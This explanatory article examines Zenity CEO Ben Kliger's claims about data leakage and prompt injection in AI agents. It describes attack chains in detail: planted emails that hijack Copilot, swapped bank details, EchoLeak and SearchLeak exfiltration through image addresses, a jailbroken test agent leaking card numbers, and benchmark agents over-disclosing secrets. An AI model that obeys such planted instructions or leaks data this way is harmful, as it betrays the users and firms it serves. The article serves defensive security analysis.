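# Ben Kliger on prompt injection and data leakage as threats to AI agents

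## Ben Kliger, Zenity and the two threats

Ben Kliger is the Israeli co-founder and chief executive of Zenity, a cybersecurity company that sells security software for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that can read data, call software tools and take actions with little or no human approval of each step. Since 2024 Kliger has argued in articles and interviews that agents with access to company data leak it easily, often with no attacker involved, and that outsiders can take them over with instructions hidden in the emails and files they read. He considers these hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, practically impossible to filter out. By 2025 he had shifted his emphasis, telling security teams that the real threat was the agent's own behaviour rather than the text it receives.

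Like Zenity, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, identifies both threats. Its August 2026 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), and the disclosure of sensitive information second, according to SC Media.

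### From Unit 8200 to Zenity

Kliger described his career in *Following in the footsteps of Wiz*, a May 2026 article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. He did his military service in Unit 8200, an Israeli army intelligence unit, first as a systems operator and then, after about two years, in cybersecurity. He then spent about a year at the Prime Minister's Office and two years at the consulting firm Deloitte, where he worked on data security systems and penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's network. In 2014 he became a product manager at Fortscale, a start-up that looked for signs of attack in how users and machines behaved, a method close to the one he now recommends for AI agents.

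He then joined Microsoft, in 2015 according to *Ben Kliger*, a profile on a podcast site. Kliger told Globes that he stayed five and a half years, but said nearly six in *Zenity*, a Pulse 2.0 interview whose content dates it to late 2024. He managed cloud security products, including Microsoft Defender for Cloud, and in the same division he met Michael Bargury, who became Zenity's co-founder and is now its chief technology officer.

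The two men noticed that employees all over Microsoft were building their own apps, automations and bots without the IT department. They were using low-code platforms, which let people who do not program build applications. Many of these tools had access to sensitive internal data, Kliger told Pulse 2.0, and their builders had configured them poorly. A professional developer's code normally goes through review, testing and automatic scanning before anyone uses it. An app that someone in the finance department builds skips those steps, and it may contain no conventional code to scan.

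Zenity, which Kliger and Bargury founded in 2021, set out to supply the missing checks. Its software identified what employees had built, assessed the risks and enforced rules on it. Kliger still described the business this way in early 2024, when he spoke to the podcast host Brett in *Securing Citizen Development*. "Citizen development" is the industry's name for software that business staff build themselves. Zenity also helped start OWASP's list of low-code risks, and describes itself in Zenity (2024) as a founding member of that project, so its links with OWASP predate its interest in agents.

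With language models, employees who once had to connect a document store to an email program step by step could ask for the finished automation in a sentence. Soon they could build agents too. Kliger denies that Zenity changed course in response. In M12's *Founders Feature* (2025) he called the move to agents "a natural progression", because everything the company did for low-code software applied to agents as well. This history helps explain why, in his 2024 articles, he treats a copilot, meaning an AI assistant built into workplace software, largely as one more application that untrained people configure, with the familiar faults in sharing, permissions and credentials. It also explains why he never advises companies to ban the tools. He told M12 that security teams used to block employees' home-made apps, and that he founded Zenity to offer an alternative.

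### How an agent handles a request

Kliger's early articles discuss Microsoft 365 Copilot (hereafter Copilot), the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, more than any other product. In *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture*, Sanfilippo uses a sample request to show how such a system gets from a question to an action. A user asks Copilot to create a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The ticket should cover the changes that a colleague named Jim described in his last email and be due by the next maintenance date.

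The language model was not trained on Jim's email, so Copilot has to find it first. It searches Microsoft Graph, a set of services that gives access to an organisation's documents, emails, calendars and Teams conversations. It then adds the results to the user's prompt so that the model can answer from them. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* describes this as happening "behind the scenes". Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and Microsoft calls this step grounding. According to Microsoft, Copilot can reach only data that the individual user is authorised to see.

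The model therefore receives a single text containing both the user's request and Jim's email, and generates a response from it. Copilot processes this response further before anything appears on the screen. Microsoft lists additional searches of the company's data, checks for security, compliance and privacy, and the generation of commands. Jira is not a Microsoft program, so Copilot needs a plugin to reach it, a connector that lets the assistant read from or write to outside software. The plugin passes the details to Jira, which creates the ticket.

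In the simpler case, the user wants only an answer, and a person reads the reply and decides what to do with it. Kliger showed how much depends on that person with an example in BetaNews' *Securing AI copilots is critical*. A financial analyst asks a copilot whether to approve a customer for a line of credit. The copilot searches corporate data, compares the customer with people of similar wealth and gives its view. Kliger thought this appropriate in some cases. He then asked readers to imagine a copilot with the same access acting on its own for the analyst, followed by many such copilots working for users in different regions and business units. Even if the copilot can reach no more data than before, a mistaken or manipulated answer now becomes an action before anyone has looked at it.

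### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the way a model takes in requests and retrieved material together. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, explains that this works because a language model cannot reliably tell data from instructions. A developer can label a passage as information only, but the label is just more text, and the model may still act on the passage.

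In a direct prompt injection, a user types text that makes the model disregard its operator's instructions. For example, an operator may have told a customer-service bot never to reveal other customers' records, and the user looks for wording that makes the bot reveal them. Kliger meant this form when he compared prompt injection, in insideHPC's *Low Code/No Code* (2024), to "short-circuiting the bot" so that it overrides its programming. Because the attacker needs access to the bot, the article dwelt on bots that anyone in the company, including guests, can open without logging in.

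An indirect prompt injection needs no such access. The attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and the model reads them later while working for someone else. Suppose the last email from "Jim" came from an impostor and contained a line telling the assistant to also copy the customer's contract into the ticket. The user's request is harmless, but retrieval puts the impostor's line into the model's input, and the plugin lets the model carry it out. *Agentic AI and Security* describes the same sequence with a programming assistant. A developer asks Anthropic's Claude about the newest issue reported on a software project. An attacker wrote that issue and included a request to post the developer's private keys on a public website, and Claude may well comply.

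Copilot's permission limit offers little protection here. The assistant opens documents with the victim's permissions, so a successful attacker can reach whatever the victim can. The limit does protect files the victim can't read.

Kliger's own writing moved from the first form to the second within a few months. In the BetaNews and insideHPC articles, the danger comes from someone who asks a copilot questions. By December 2024, in Security Boulevard's *The Biggest Risks of AI Apps, Agents and Copilots* (2024), he was warning of hidden instructions in emails and calendar invitations. In between, at the Black Hat security conference that summer, Zenity's researchers had shown how an outsider could take control of a company's copilot.

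### Leakage and exfiltration

Kliger often mentions data leakage and data exfiltration together without defining either. Data leakage means that data reaches people or systems that should not have it, with or without an attacker, while data exfiltration means that an attacker deliberately removes data.

One of Kliger's examples in insideHPC is an accidental leak. An employee asks an AI tool to build an app, the tool misinterprets the request, and the finished app sends a company data set to the employee's personal Gmail account. The Jira request could cause a similar leak if Copilot copied a confidential paragraph from Jim's genuine email into a ticket that outside contractors can read. Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* (2026) describes how Zenity Labs, Zenity's research team, demonstrated exfiltration. Once a user had given ChatGPT a poisoned document, an attacker could steal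 company data through the services linked to the chatbot, Google Drive and SharePoint among them.

The two problems need different fixes. A company can reduce leakage by correcting its sharing settings and withdrawing permissions that people do not need. These measures do not make a hidden instruction less likely to work, but they reduce the amount of data it can expose.

### What Kliger has published, and whose research it rests on

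Kliger makes his case in short pieces for business and security readers. The fullest are his three signed articles of 2024, for insideHPC, BetaNews and Security Boulevard. The 2025 pieces are a blog post that Zenity published after he appeared on stage at Microsoft's Build conference, the M12 interview, and a conversation with the website Safety Detectives, which Zenity republished. The Safety Detectives conversation contains his clearest statements about agent behaviour. In 2026 he spoke to Globes and then, when Zenity announced new funding in August, to the Israeli business daily Calcalist for *Zenity raises $125 million Series C* and to Gordon, Fortune's Asia editor, for *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round* (2026). In these pieces Kliger offers arguments, illustrations and advice, but does not report experiments of his own.

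The experiments come mostly from Bargury and Zenity Labs. Besides the ChatGPT demonstration, the Labs team found a critical vulnerability in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. It also showed that one malicious calendar invitation could hijack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and get into an unlocked password vault. Under the name AgentFlayer, it published zero-click attacks, which work without any action by the victim. In his review of 2024 on the company blog, Kliger credits the Labs team with the Black Hat research and with discovering data leaks that affected users of Microsoft Fabric, a data platform. The technical findings, and the words used to present them, are therefore the researchers' own. Kliger adds the argument about what companies should do in response.

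### Commercial interest

Zenity sells the remedy Kliger recommends. Its runtime monitoring software watches agents as they work and can allow, change or block an action before it takes effect. In the Safety Detectives interview, Kliger named Zenity among the ways to set limits on what agents may do. In August 2026 the company raised $125 million in a round led by the investment firm Norwest, bringing its total funding to about $185 million. Around $10 million of that round went to employees and founders who sold some of their shares, according to Calcalist.

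Microsoft is a backer of Zenity, a sales partner, and the maker of products that Zenity attacks in its research. In July 2024 Microsoft's venture fund, M12, led a strategic investment in Zenity, and Kliger said the two companies would work on a joint plan for selling to their shared customers. Shortly afterwards, at Black Hat, Zenity's researchers showed how to hijack Microsoft 365 Copilot. Zenity then launched a security product for Copilot, and its announcement mentioned both the research and the investment. The announcement of Zenity's 2026 funding round does not list M12 among the investors.

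These ties could bias Kliger in either direction, because Zenity benefits both when companies fear their agents and when Microsoft is happy. The researchers still publish flaws in Microsoft's products, which suggests that the investment has not silenced them. The first incentive calls for more caution, especially when Kliger describes how common or severe the danger is. He told Brett in early 2024 that Zenity never tries to scare customers. Yet that December he wrote in Security Boulevard that people who hack an AI system "gain access to everything", which is an overstatement for an assistant that, according to Microsoft, can access only what its user has permission to access.

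## Data leakage through sharing, permissions and borrowed credentials

In June 2024 Kliger wrote in insideHPC that data leakage was the "primary security risk" of building software with AI. He was concerned more with the settings around the language model than with the model itself. He argued that people who ask an assistant to build an app often assume it has also set up access rights and sharing, when it usually has not. In that article and the one in BetaNews, he described five ways data can leak: bots that need no login, plugins that run under their builder's identity, excessive permissions, unvetted connectors and guest accounts.

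In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers confirmed that companies make these mistakes. They published a list of ten misconfigurations they see in real agents, with the remedies available in Copilot Studio. The ten include agents open to the whole organisation, agents that require no login and agents that use their author's credentials. The researchers gave no counts, so the list doesn't show how common the mistakes are.

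### Bots without a login

Kliger wrote that many tools did not by default require people to log in before using a copilot that a colleague had published. An employee could build a bot for two teammates and unknowingly open it to everyone in the company's tenant, its own area of the Microsoft cloud. According to Microsoft's documentation, the "No authentication" setting in Copilot Studio lets anyone who has the link chat with the bot, including people outside the tenant.

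A bot without a login can give visitors access to a company database if its builder connected it with the builder's own credentials, although the same documentation states that such a bot can reach only public information. In an example from Microsoft's researchers, a support worker connects a help desk agent to internal customer tables and switches off the login, reasoning that only employees will use it. The security team receives no alert.

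Default permissions in Microsoft Power Apps led to a data leak in 2021, before the current wave of agents. OWASP cites the leak in its newer risk list for citizen development, which also covers AI agents.

Copilot Studio has closed most of this route by changing a default. It now steers builders towards Microsoft's own sign-in service and warns them, both while they build and when they publish, if they choose not to use it. Older "classic" chatbots still start with no login, so companies have to find those themselves. Administrators can also forbid the no-login setting. Microsoft's *Configure authentication controls for agents* describes a control, still in preview, that stops a published agent from answering users if it breaks this rule, until someone fixes it.

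### Borrowed credentials

Kliger called the next fault credential sharing. When an employee builds a plugin, the default settings may make it log in to other systems as that employee. Everyone who uses the plugin then has the builder's access, and the logs show the builder's name no matter who used it. *LCNC-SEC-01*, the first entry in OWASP's low-code list, lists the same fault under the name account impersonation. Kliger stressed that security teams can no longer tell who did what, and that an intruder can use the borrowed access to move from one system to the next.

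Sources disagree about how far Microsoft has dealt with this. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* describes the builder's credentials as the default in Copilot Studio "for many months". Microsoft's researchers wrote in February 2026 that tools now use the credentials of the person chatting, and that a scan warns builders who change this. But they also called the builder's credentials the default "of certain tools", and TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* reports that a tool's connection defaults to the builder's credentials. The default probably varies by tool. In 2025 Microsoft gave administrators a way to block the use of builders' credentials, but according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, builders can still use them until an administrator blocks them.

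### Excessive permissions and the bank analyst

Kliger's example of a bank analyst who asks a copilot whether to approve a customer for credit shows where access control fails and where it does not apply.

Suppose the analyst uses the standard Copilot. It searches with the analyst's permissions, finds the records of customers with similar wealth, and recommends approval. Access control has worked, because the analyst was entitled to open every one of those records, but it doesn't determine which parts of a record belong in a particular answer. So the answer may also include another customer's name and balance, and the analyst may paste it into a letter to the applicant.

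Now suppose the analyst builds a credit copilot whose plugin uses the analyst's own login, and shares it with branch staff. A clerk who has no access to the customer database asks the same question. The database checks the analyst's login and returns the records. Access control has failed because it checked the analyst's access instead of the clerk's. If the copilot also doesn't require users to log in, a contractor with the link could get the same answer.

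Making the plugin use the clerk's credentials would stop the second leak but not the first. Kliger mentioned the first problem in BetaNews, as the worry about a copilot "spitting back data that you don't need to know", but he did not develop it, and he mainly advised finding and correcting badly configured plugins.

### Connectors and guests

A connector can leak data even when its builder has set it up properly. Kliger noted that Microsoft had made thousands of them available at its Build conference in 2024, and that employees could write their own and store them where security teams never looked. If one contained malicious software, every app that used it would be affected. He compared the possible scale to SolarWinds, the 2020 attack in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates to reach its customers.

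At Build 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of policies that let administrators specify which connectors builders may use. Agents can also reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links, and Copilot Studio treats these links as connectors that need the IT department's approval. These controls work only if someone uses them and judges the connectors well. Builders can also bypass connectors by having an agent call a web address directly, which is another of the ten misconfigurations.

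Guest accounts, which companies create for contractors and other outsiders, expose all these faults to more people. *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security*, a Zenity press release published by CIO Influence, describes a more direct attack in which a guest with a trial licence for a low-code platform can switch to the company's directory and gain something close to an administrator's powers on that platform. Limits on sharing reduce this exposure, but a company that works with outsiders can't simply abolish guest accounts.

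For all five problems, Kliger first recommended an inventory of what employees had built and what data it accessed. Datadog Security Labs' *Copilot Studio logging gaps* supports his view that this can be hard. Datadog's researchers changed an agent's login settings in tests, and the log entry they expected from Microsoft's documentation did not appear.

### Questioning an overshared bot

Broad sharing also makes it easier to carry out direct prompt injection, the main form in these two articles. Kliger included "unknowing insiders" among the people who might question a bot until it reveals too much, since an employee can stumble on another customer's data without meaning harm. Neither article discusses remote copilot execution, Zenity's name for an outsider taking control through content that the copilot reads.

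The security company Tenable tried the direct form in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). Its researchers built a travel-booking agent, gave it restrictive instructions and loaded it with invented customers and credit card numbers. The agent refused to list its tools until they presented the request as its own instructions. Getting the card numbers was easier. They asked for reservations 23 to 25, and the agent returned all three. They also got it to change the price of a trip to $0.

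Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches one record at a time, expecting it to limit each user to one reservation, but the agent ran the tool three times. Nothing in the set-up checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking, so a login alone would not have helped. Tenable sells AI security software and designed this agent itself, so the test shows how the fault works but not how many companies have it.

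### Zenity's 2024 figures

The figures behind Kliger's side of the argument come from Zenity's *The State of Enterprise Copilots & Low-Code Development in 2024*, released in September 2024. The study reported that the average large enterprise had nearly 80,000 apps and copilots built outside the normal development process, with 49,438 vulnerabilities among them. It also reported 8,641 instances of untrusted guests having access to these apps. According to the press release, more than 6,200 guests had privileged access.

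Zenity gathered the data from "many of the world's largest organizations" in technology, healthcare, manufacturing, energy and financial services, so the averages describe very large companies. Zenity does not state in the release how many organizations it studied or how it chose them. Kliger mentions supporting "our customers" in his comment there, so the sample may lean towards firms that had already gone looking for this kind of problem.

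The average enterprise had built just over 2,600 copilots, about 3% of the 80,000 total, and Zenity classed 63% of them as overshared. That is roughly 1,600 overshared copilots per company, the figure most relevant to Kliger's argument. The 80,000 figure has nevertheless been repeated more widely, and Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $38M Series B Funding Round to Secure Agentic AI* relabels the total as "AI agents, apps, and automations".

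The best-known finding, that 62% of the apps are vulnerable, may be too high. Zenity's *The State of Enterprise Copilots and Low-Code Development Webinar* presents it as the share of apps and copilots with "at least one security violation". But 49,438 vulnerabilities divided by 80,000 apps is 61.8%, and a slightly smaller number of apps would give 62%. This suggests that Zenity divided vulnerabilities by apps, which gives the share of affected apps only if no app has more than one vulnerability. If affected apps had two each on average, the true share would be about 31%.

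Zenity's *The State of Enterprise Copilots and Low-Code Development* classified the risks with OWASP's list for low-code software, which Zenity had helped to start. OWASP has a separate list for language-model applications. According to the study, the main causes were authorisation misuse, authentication failures, and poor handling of data and secrets such as passwords. A low-code form with no language model in it can have all of these faults. The study therefore supports Kliger's complaint about careless configuration, but it is weak evidence about AI agents in particular.

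### The "super admins" statistic

In BetaNews, Kliger also wrote that Microsoft had found that over half of "Copilot identities" were super admins and over half of permissions were high-risk. Both numbers appear in Microsoft's one-page summary *How do cloud permission risks impact your organization?* (2023), but there they describe accounts on the cloud platforms Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, not Copilot.

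The full study, Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), draws on more than 500 risk assessments and does not mention Copilot. It defines a super admin as a user or workload with access to all permissions and all resources. Workloads, which are pieces of software such as apps, scripts or virtual machines, made up over 40% of the super admins.

Kliger might instead have meant the follow-up, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), which classed more than half of 209 million cloud identities as "super identities". That report also covers cloud infrastructure, and its wording is further from his. Either way, the word "Copilot" in his sentence is a mistake, and the statistic doesn't measure how much an office worker's assistant can read.

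### Leakage without an attacker or a misconfiguration

The stronger evidence for Kliger's general claim came two years later, from researchers who measured what agents disclose when everyone involved is honest. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (May 2026) reported violation rates of up to 51%. The figure comes from *CI-Work*, a benchmark by Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft.

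They built on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. A salary figure may be proper in a message to the personnel department but not in one to a supplier. Each of the 125 simulated office tasks required an agent to search a user's emails, chats and meeting notes and then write to someone. By default, the searches turned up four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. In one case, an agent negotiating a software renewal told the vendor about the company's negotiating tactics, contingency budget and a planned acquisition.

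The researchers tested nine models. The table gives average results for five of them.

| Model | Tasks with at least one improper disclosure | Sensitive items disclosed | Necessary items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

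The 51% figure is the worst model's rate, and it measures the share of tasks with any disclosure, not the share of secrets disclosed. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate partly because it left out so much, including nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that conveyed more of the necessary material also tended to leak more.

GPT-5 showed some caution with outsiders, disclosing something improper in 17% of messages to them, against 42% of messages between peers. The agent's violation rate nearly doubled when users listed relevant sources for it without first removing sensitive ones. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones, and extra reasoning helped GPT-5 only slightly. An instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also cut the share of necessary items conveyed from 93% to 81%.

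These rates do not show how often agents leak at work, because every task contained material that the agent could wrongly disclose and a language model simulated the office tools. Another model judged the results, agreeing with human reviewers 83% to 91% of the time. All nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The basic finding also has support from tests of agents that operate websites for a user, described in *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025). Those agents too disclosed sensitive information that the task did not require, and changing their system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) helped little.

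In the office benchmark, the agent was searching its own user's files, so requiring a login or the correct credentials would not have prevented the leaks. This part of the leakage problem is structural, because an assistant that reads widely for one person and writes to another has to judge what the recipient may know. The same problem arises when the recipient is another agent, which *Loose Lips* (2026) examines with a separate benchmark. Fu told LeadDev that companies "cannot just trust the model itself", and recommended filtering material by the recipient's role before it reaches the model. This goes further than Kliger's 2024 advice to clean up plugins and sharing settings, because it limits what an agent may use for a task even when its user is entitled to the data.

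## Indirect prompt injection and whether it can be fixed

Limiting the data an agent may use for a task reduces mistakes, but it does less to stop an outsider who can write the agent's instructions. Kliger turned to this danger in his December 2024 Security Boulevard article. He called it "remote copilot execution", by analogy with remote code execution, a long-known class of flaw that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

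Kliger uses the term "promptware" for emails, calendar invitations and other messages that carry hidden instructions. The victim doesn't have to open the message, and Kliger warned that Copilot reads even those that land in the spam folder. From then on, he wrote, the attacker can make the copilot work for them. An employee who asks for the company's travel policy, for example, might get a convincing answer with a link that installs malware.

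### A way in, control and a way out

Bargury and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat broke the attack into three parts in their 2024 Black Hat talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*. An attacker needs a way in, control of the copilot's instructions, and a way out or some other way to cause harm.

In Kliger's example, someone asks a copilot for a customer's bank account so that an agent can wire the customer money, and an attacker substitutes a different account. Kliger wrote that the attacker would "intercept" the file the copilot was reading, but in the attack his colleagues demonstrated, they only had to send a message.

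The attacker sends an email that mentions the customer and some bank details, so that Copilot's search finds it when someone asks for them. According to the slides, Copilot also read Teams messages from other companies and did not distinguish outside senders from colleagues. Once retrieved, the email tells Copilot to rely on it and disregard every other source, which gives the attacker control. Bargury's team also learned to control the references shown with an answer, so a false account number could come with a reassuring citation. Someone who trusts the answer could then send money to the wrong account, without any data leaving the company.

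The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* confirms that Bargury got Copilot to swap one set of bank details for another, but a person received the answer there and could have checked it. Kliger added an agent that makes the payment without anyone checking.

### The argument from unlimited wordings

Kliger argued that people can phrase a malicious instruction in infinitely many ways, so security teams can't list them all. He concluded that defending against prompt injection is "essentially impossible", and that companies should instead check in real time that agents follow their proper instructions. Yet the same article tells companies to make sure promptware "can't get into your organization", which would require the kind of filter he had ruled out.

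The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, as SQL injection shows. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. On a badly built website, a visitor can type SQL into a form and the database will run it. Attackers can write such fragments in unlimited ways too, but developers stop them without listing any. They use parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. Kliger's argument therefore also needs the premise that language models have no such separation.

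David C, the technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, supplied that premise a year later in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He traced the weakness to how a model works, since it only ever predicts the next token, or small piece of text. Even training a model to prioritise instructions over data only adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He also shared Kliger's view of filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers have "infinite ways to rephrase".

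The AI labs have said much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to attack its own browser agent. In one attack the model found, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks, and expected this to reduce the risk but not remove it.

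These statements concern current language models and do not prove that no model could ever separate instructions from data. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) states that preventing prompt injection is impossible "in the general case", and a commenter objected that other architectures might make prevention possible.

### How far filtering and training go

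Even a good filter may not be enough against repeated attempts. If each malicious message has an independent 1% chance of passing the filter and an attacker sends 300, the chance that the filter stops them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. A message that passes may still fail, because the model may ignore it or the attacker may have no way to get the data out.

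Assuming independence also makes repeated attacks look more effective than they are in tests. The table compares the published success rates of attacks on several models with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The tests differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
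| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the others from Schneier on Security. The gap probably arises because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but fail many times in others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Successes still rose roughly in line with attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger,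 advantages that a real attacker seldom has.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 57.1% of cases, even with extra safeguards. By July 2026, no attacks on its successor, Opus 5, succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder.

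This is the best evidence against the practical side of Kliger's claim. Training has made some models much harder to hijack, which no one would expect from the words "essentially impossible." But a low hijacking rate in a test doesn't guarantee safety, and labs are still paying people to find new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a three-week bug bounty on indirect prompt injection that several labs are sponsoring.

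### What Microsoft's patches closed

Microsoft has blocked several demonstrated attacks within months. In *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), Zenity's researchers attacked their own replica of a customer service agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent read any email sent to its inbox. One email made it reply with the contents of an internal file, and another made it send customer records from Salesforce, a sales database, to the attacker without anyone clicking anything.

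Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that now caught the malicious text. Sharbat wrote that other wordings would still work, although the article doesn't demonstrate one. It also recommends the simpler precaution of specifying which email addresses can start the agent, which would prevent strangers from starting it however they phrased their messages.

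EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security found in January 2025, combined the model's weakness with several ordinary ones. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the steps:

- An email worded like a normal request to a person got past Microsoft's injection classifier.
- When the victim later asked Copilot about something sensitive, the email's instructions made Copilot put the data into the web address of an image.
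- Copilot's output filter removed ordinary links but missed a less common way of writing them.
- The victim's software fetched the image automatically, through a Teams service that Microsoft's security rules trusted, and so delivered the data to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft also began stripping the less common links and embedded images from content arriving from outside.

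A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another route, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-42824. The attacker sends a link to Microsoft's genuine search page with instructions written into the search field, and one click makes Copilot carry them out. Copilot finds an email and puts its title into an image address. The browser requests the image before Microsoft's safeguard has finished neutralising the output, and Bing, which the safeguards trust, passes the request to the attacker. Varonis calls the early image request and the forwarding through Bing classic web bugs, and the injection through the search field a new, AI-specific one. The attack needed all three flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack.

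SearchLeak differs slightly from the attack Kliger described because its instructions arrive as if the victim had typed them, so even a model that perfectly ignored commands in emails would follow them. But the stolen data left inside a web address in both attacks, as it did in an earlier Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in July 2024 according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Microsoft closed the known routes, and researchers later found others because Copilot could still act on an attacker's text.

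The false bank details are harder to deal with because they need no link or image, so engineers have neither to block. In August 2025, SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reported that Zenity had got Google's Gemini to give out an attacker's account in place of a customer's. Zenity said that Google had declined to fix it. Google replied that it had since deployed layered defences against this type of issue, and that attackers rarely used the technique.

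### Separating instructions from data outside the model

Parameterised queries work because of how the program around the database handles text. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich applied a similar idea to agents with a system called CaMeL. It leaves the model as it is and builds the separation around it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the design as using two language models, one that sees only the user's request and plans the steps, and another that reads untrusted material but can't use tools. Conventional software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every tool call.

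In the earlier example of a Jira ticket based on Jim's last email, the planning model specifies three steps: find the email, extract the changes and create the ticket. If the email is from an impostor who also asks for a customer contract, only the reading model processes that request, and it cannot open the contract or add a step to the plan, however the request is worded. The strongest objection to Kliger's argument is that this defence works without anyone listing or recognising malicious wordings.

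In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a system where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent pasted untrusted text into its request to another, which then treated the text as a genuine instruction. In their example, an instruction planted in a database of job applicants passed through two protected agents and made a third email the applicants' details to an outsider. An extended version of CaMeL that passes such text separately reduced the rate to 0.0%.

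This protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. If the trend continues, the design will reduce completion rates less as models improve.

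An agent loses more performance when it operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that their system kept at most 57% of leading models' performance. They also found that an attacker could still deceive the agent with false information. For instance, a fake cookie notice could lead it to click on a malicious advertisement, because the plan already included dismissing such notices.

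The same limit applies to the wire transfer. Under CaMeL, a planted email can't add a payment that the user never requested. But if the user asks the agent to look up a customer's account and pay it, a false account number can enter as data, and the agent will pay that account as planned. To stop this, the company needs an old accounting control that works equally well against forged invoices: a rule on where account numbers may come from, such as a verified supplier register.

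Other tests have been less encouraging. In *INFUSE* (2026), a simplified CaMeL-style control gave no measurable protection to agents that run commands on a computer. Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, didn't measurably help either, and it cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers limit these findings to their own adaptations and did not test the full CaMeL system.

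Kliger's "essentially impossible" is therefore too strong for agents whose steps can be set in advance, but closer to the truth for open-ended assistants. If a user tells Copilot to do whatever Jim's email asks, the steps depend on the email, and no planner can write them without reading it. For such cases, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the company's payment tools. This supports Kliger's advice to concentrate on what agents can do, though the restriction should be part of the agent's design, in place before any runtime monitoring begins.

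### Does an attacker gain "access to everything"?

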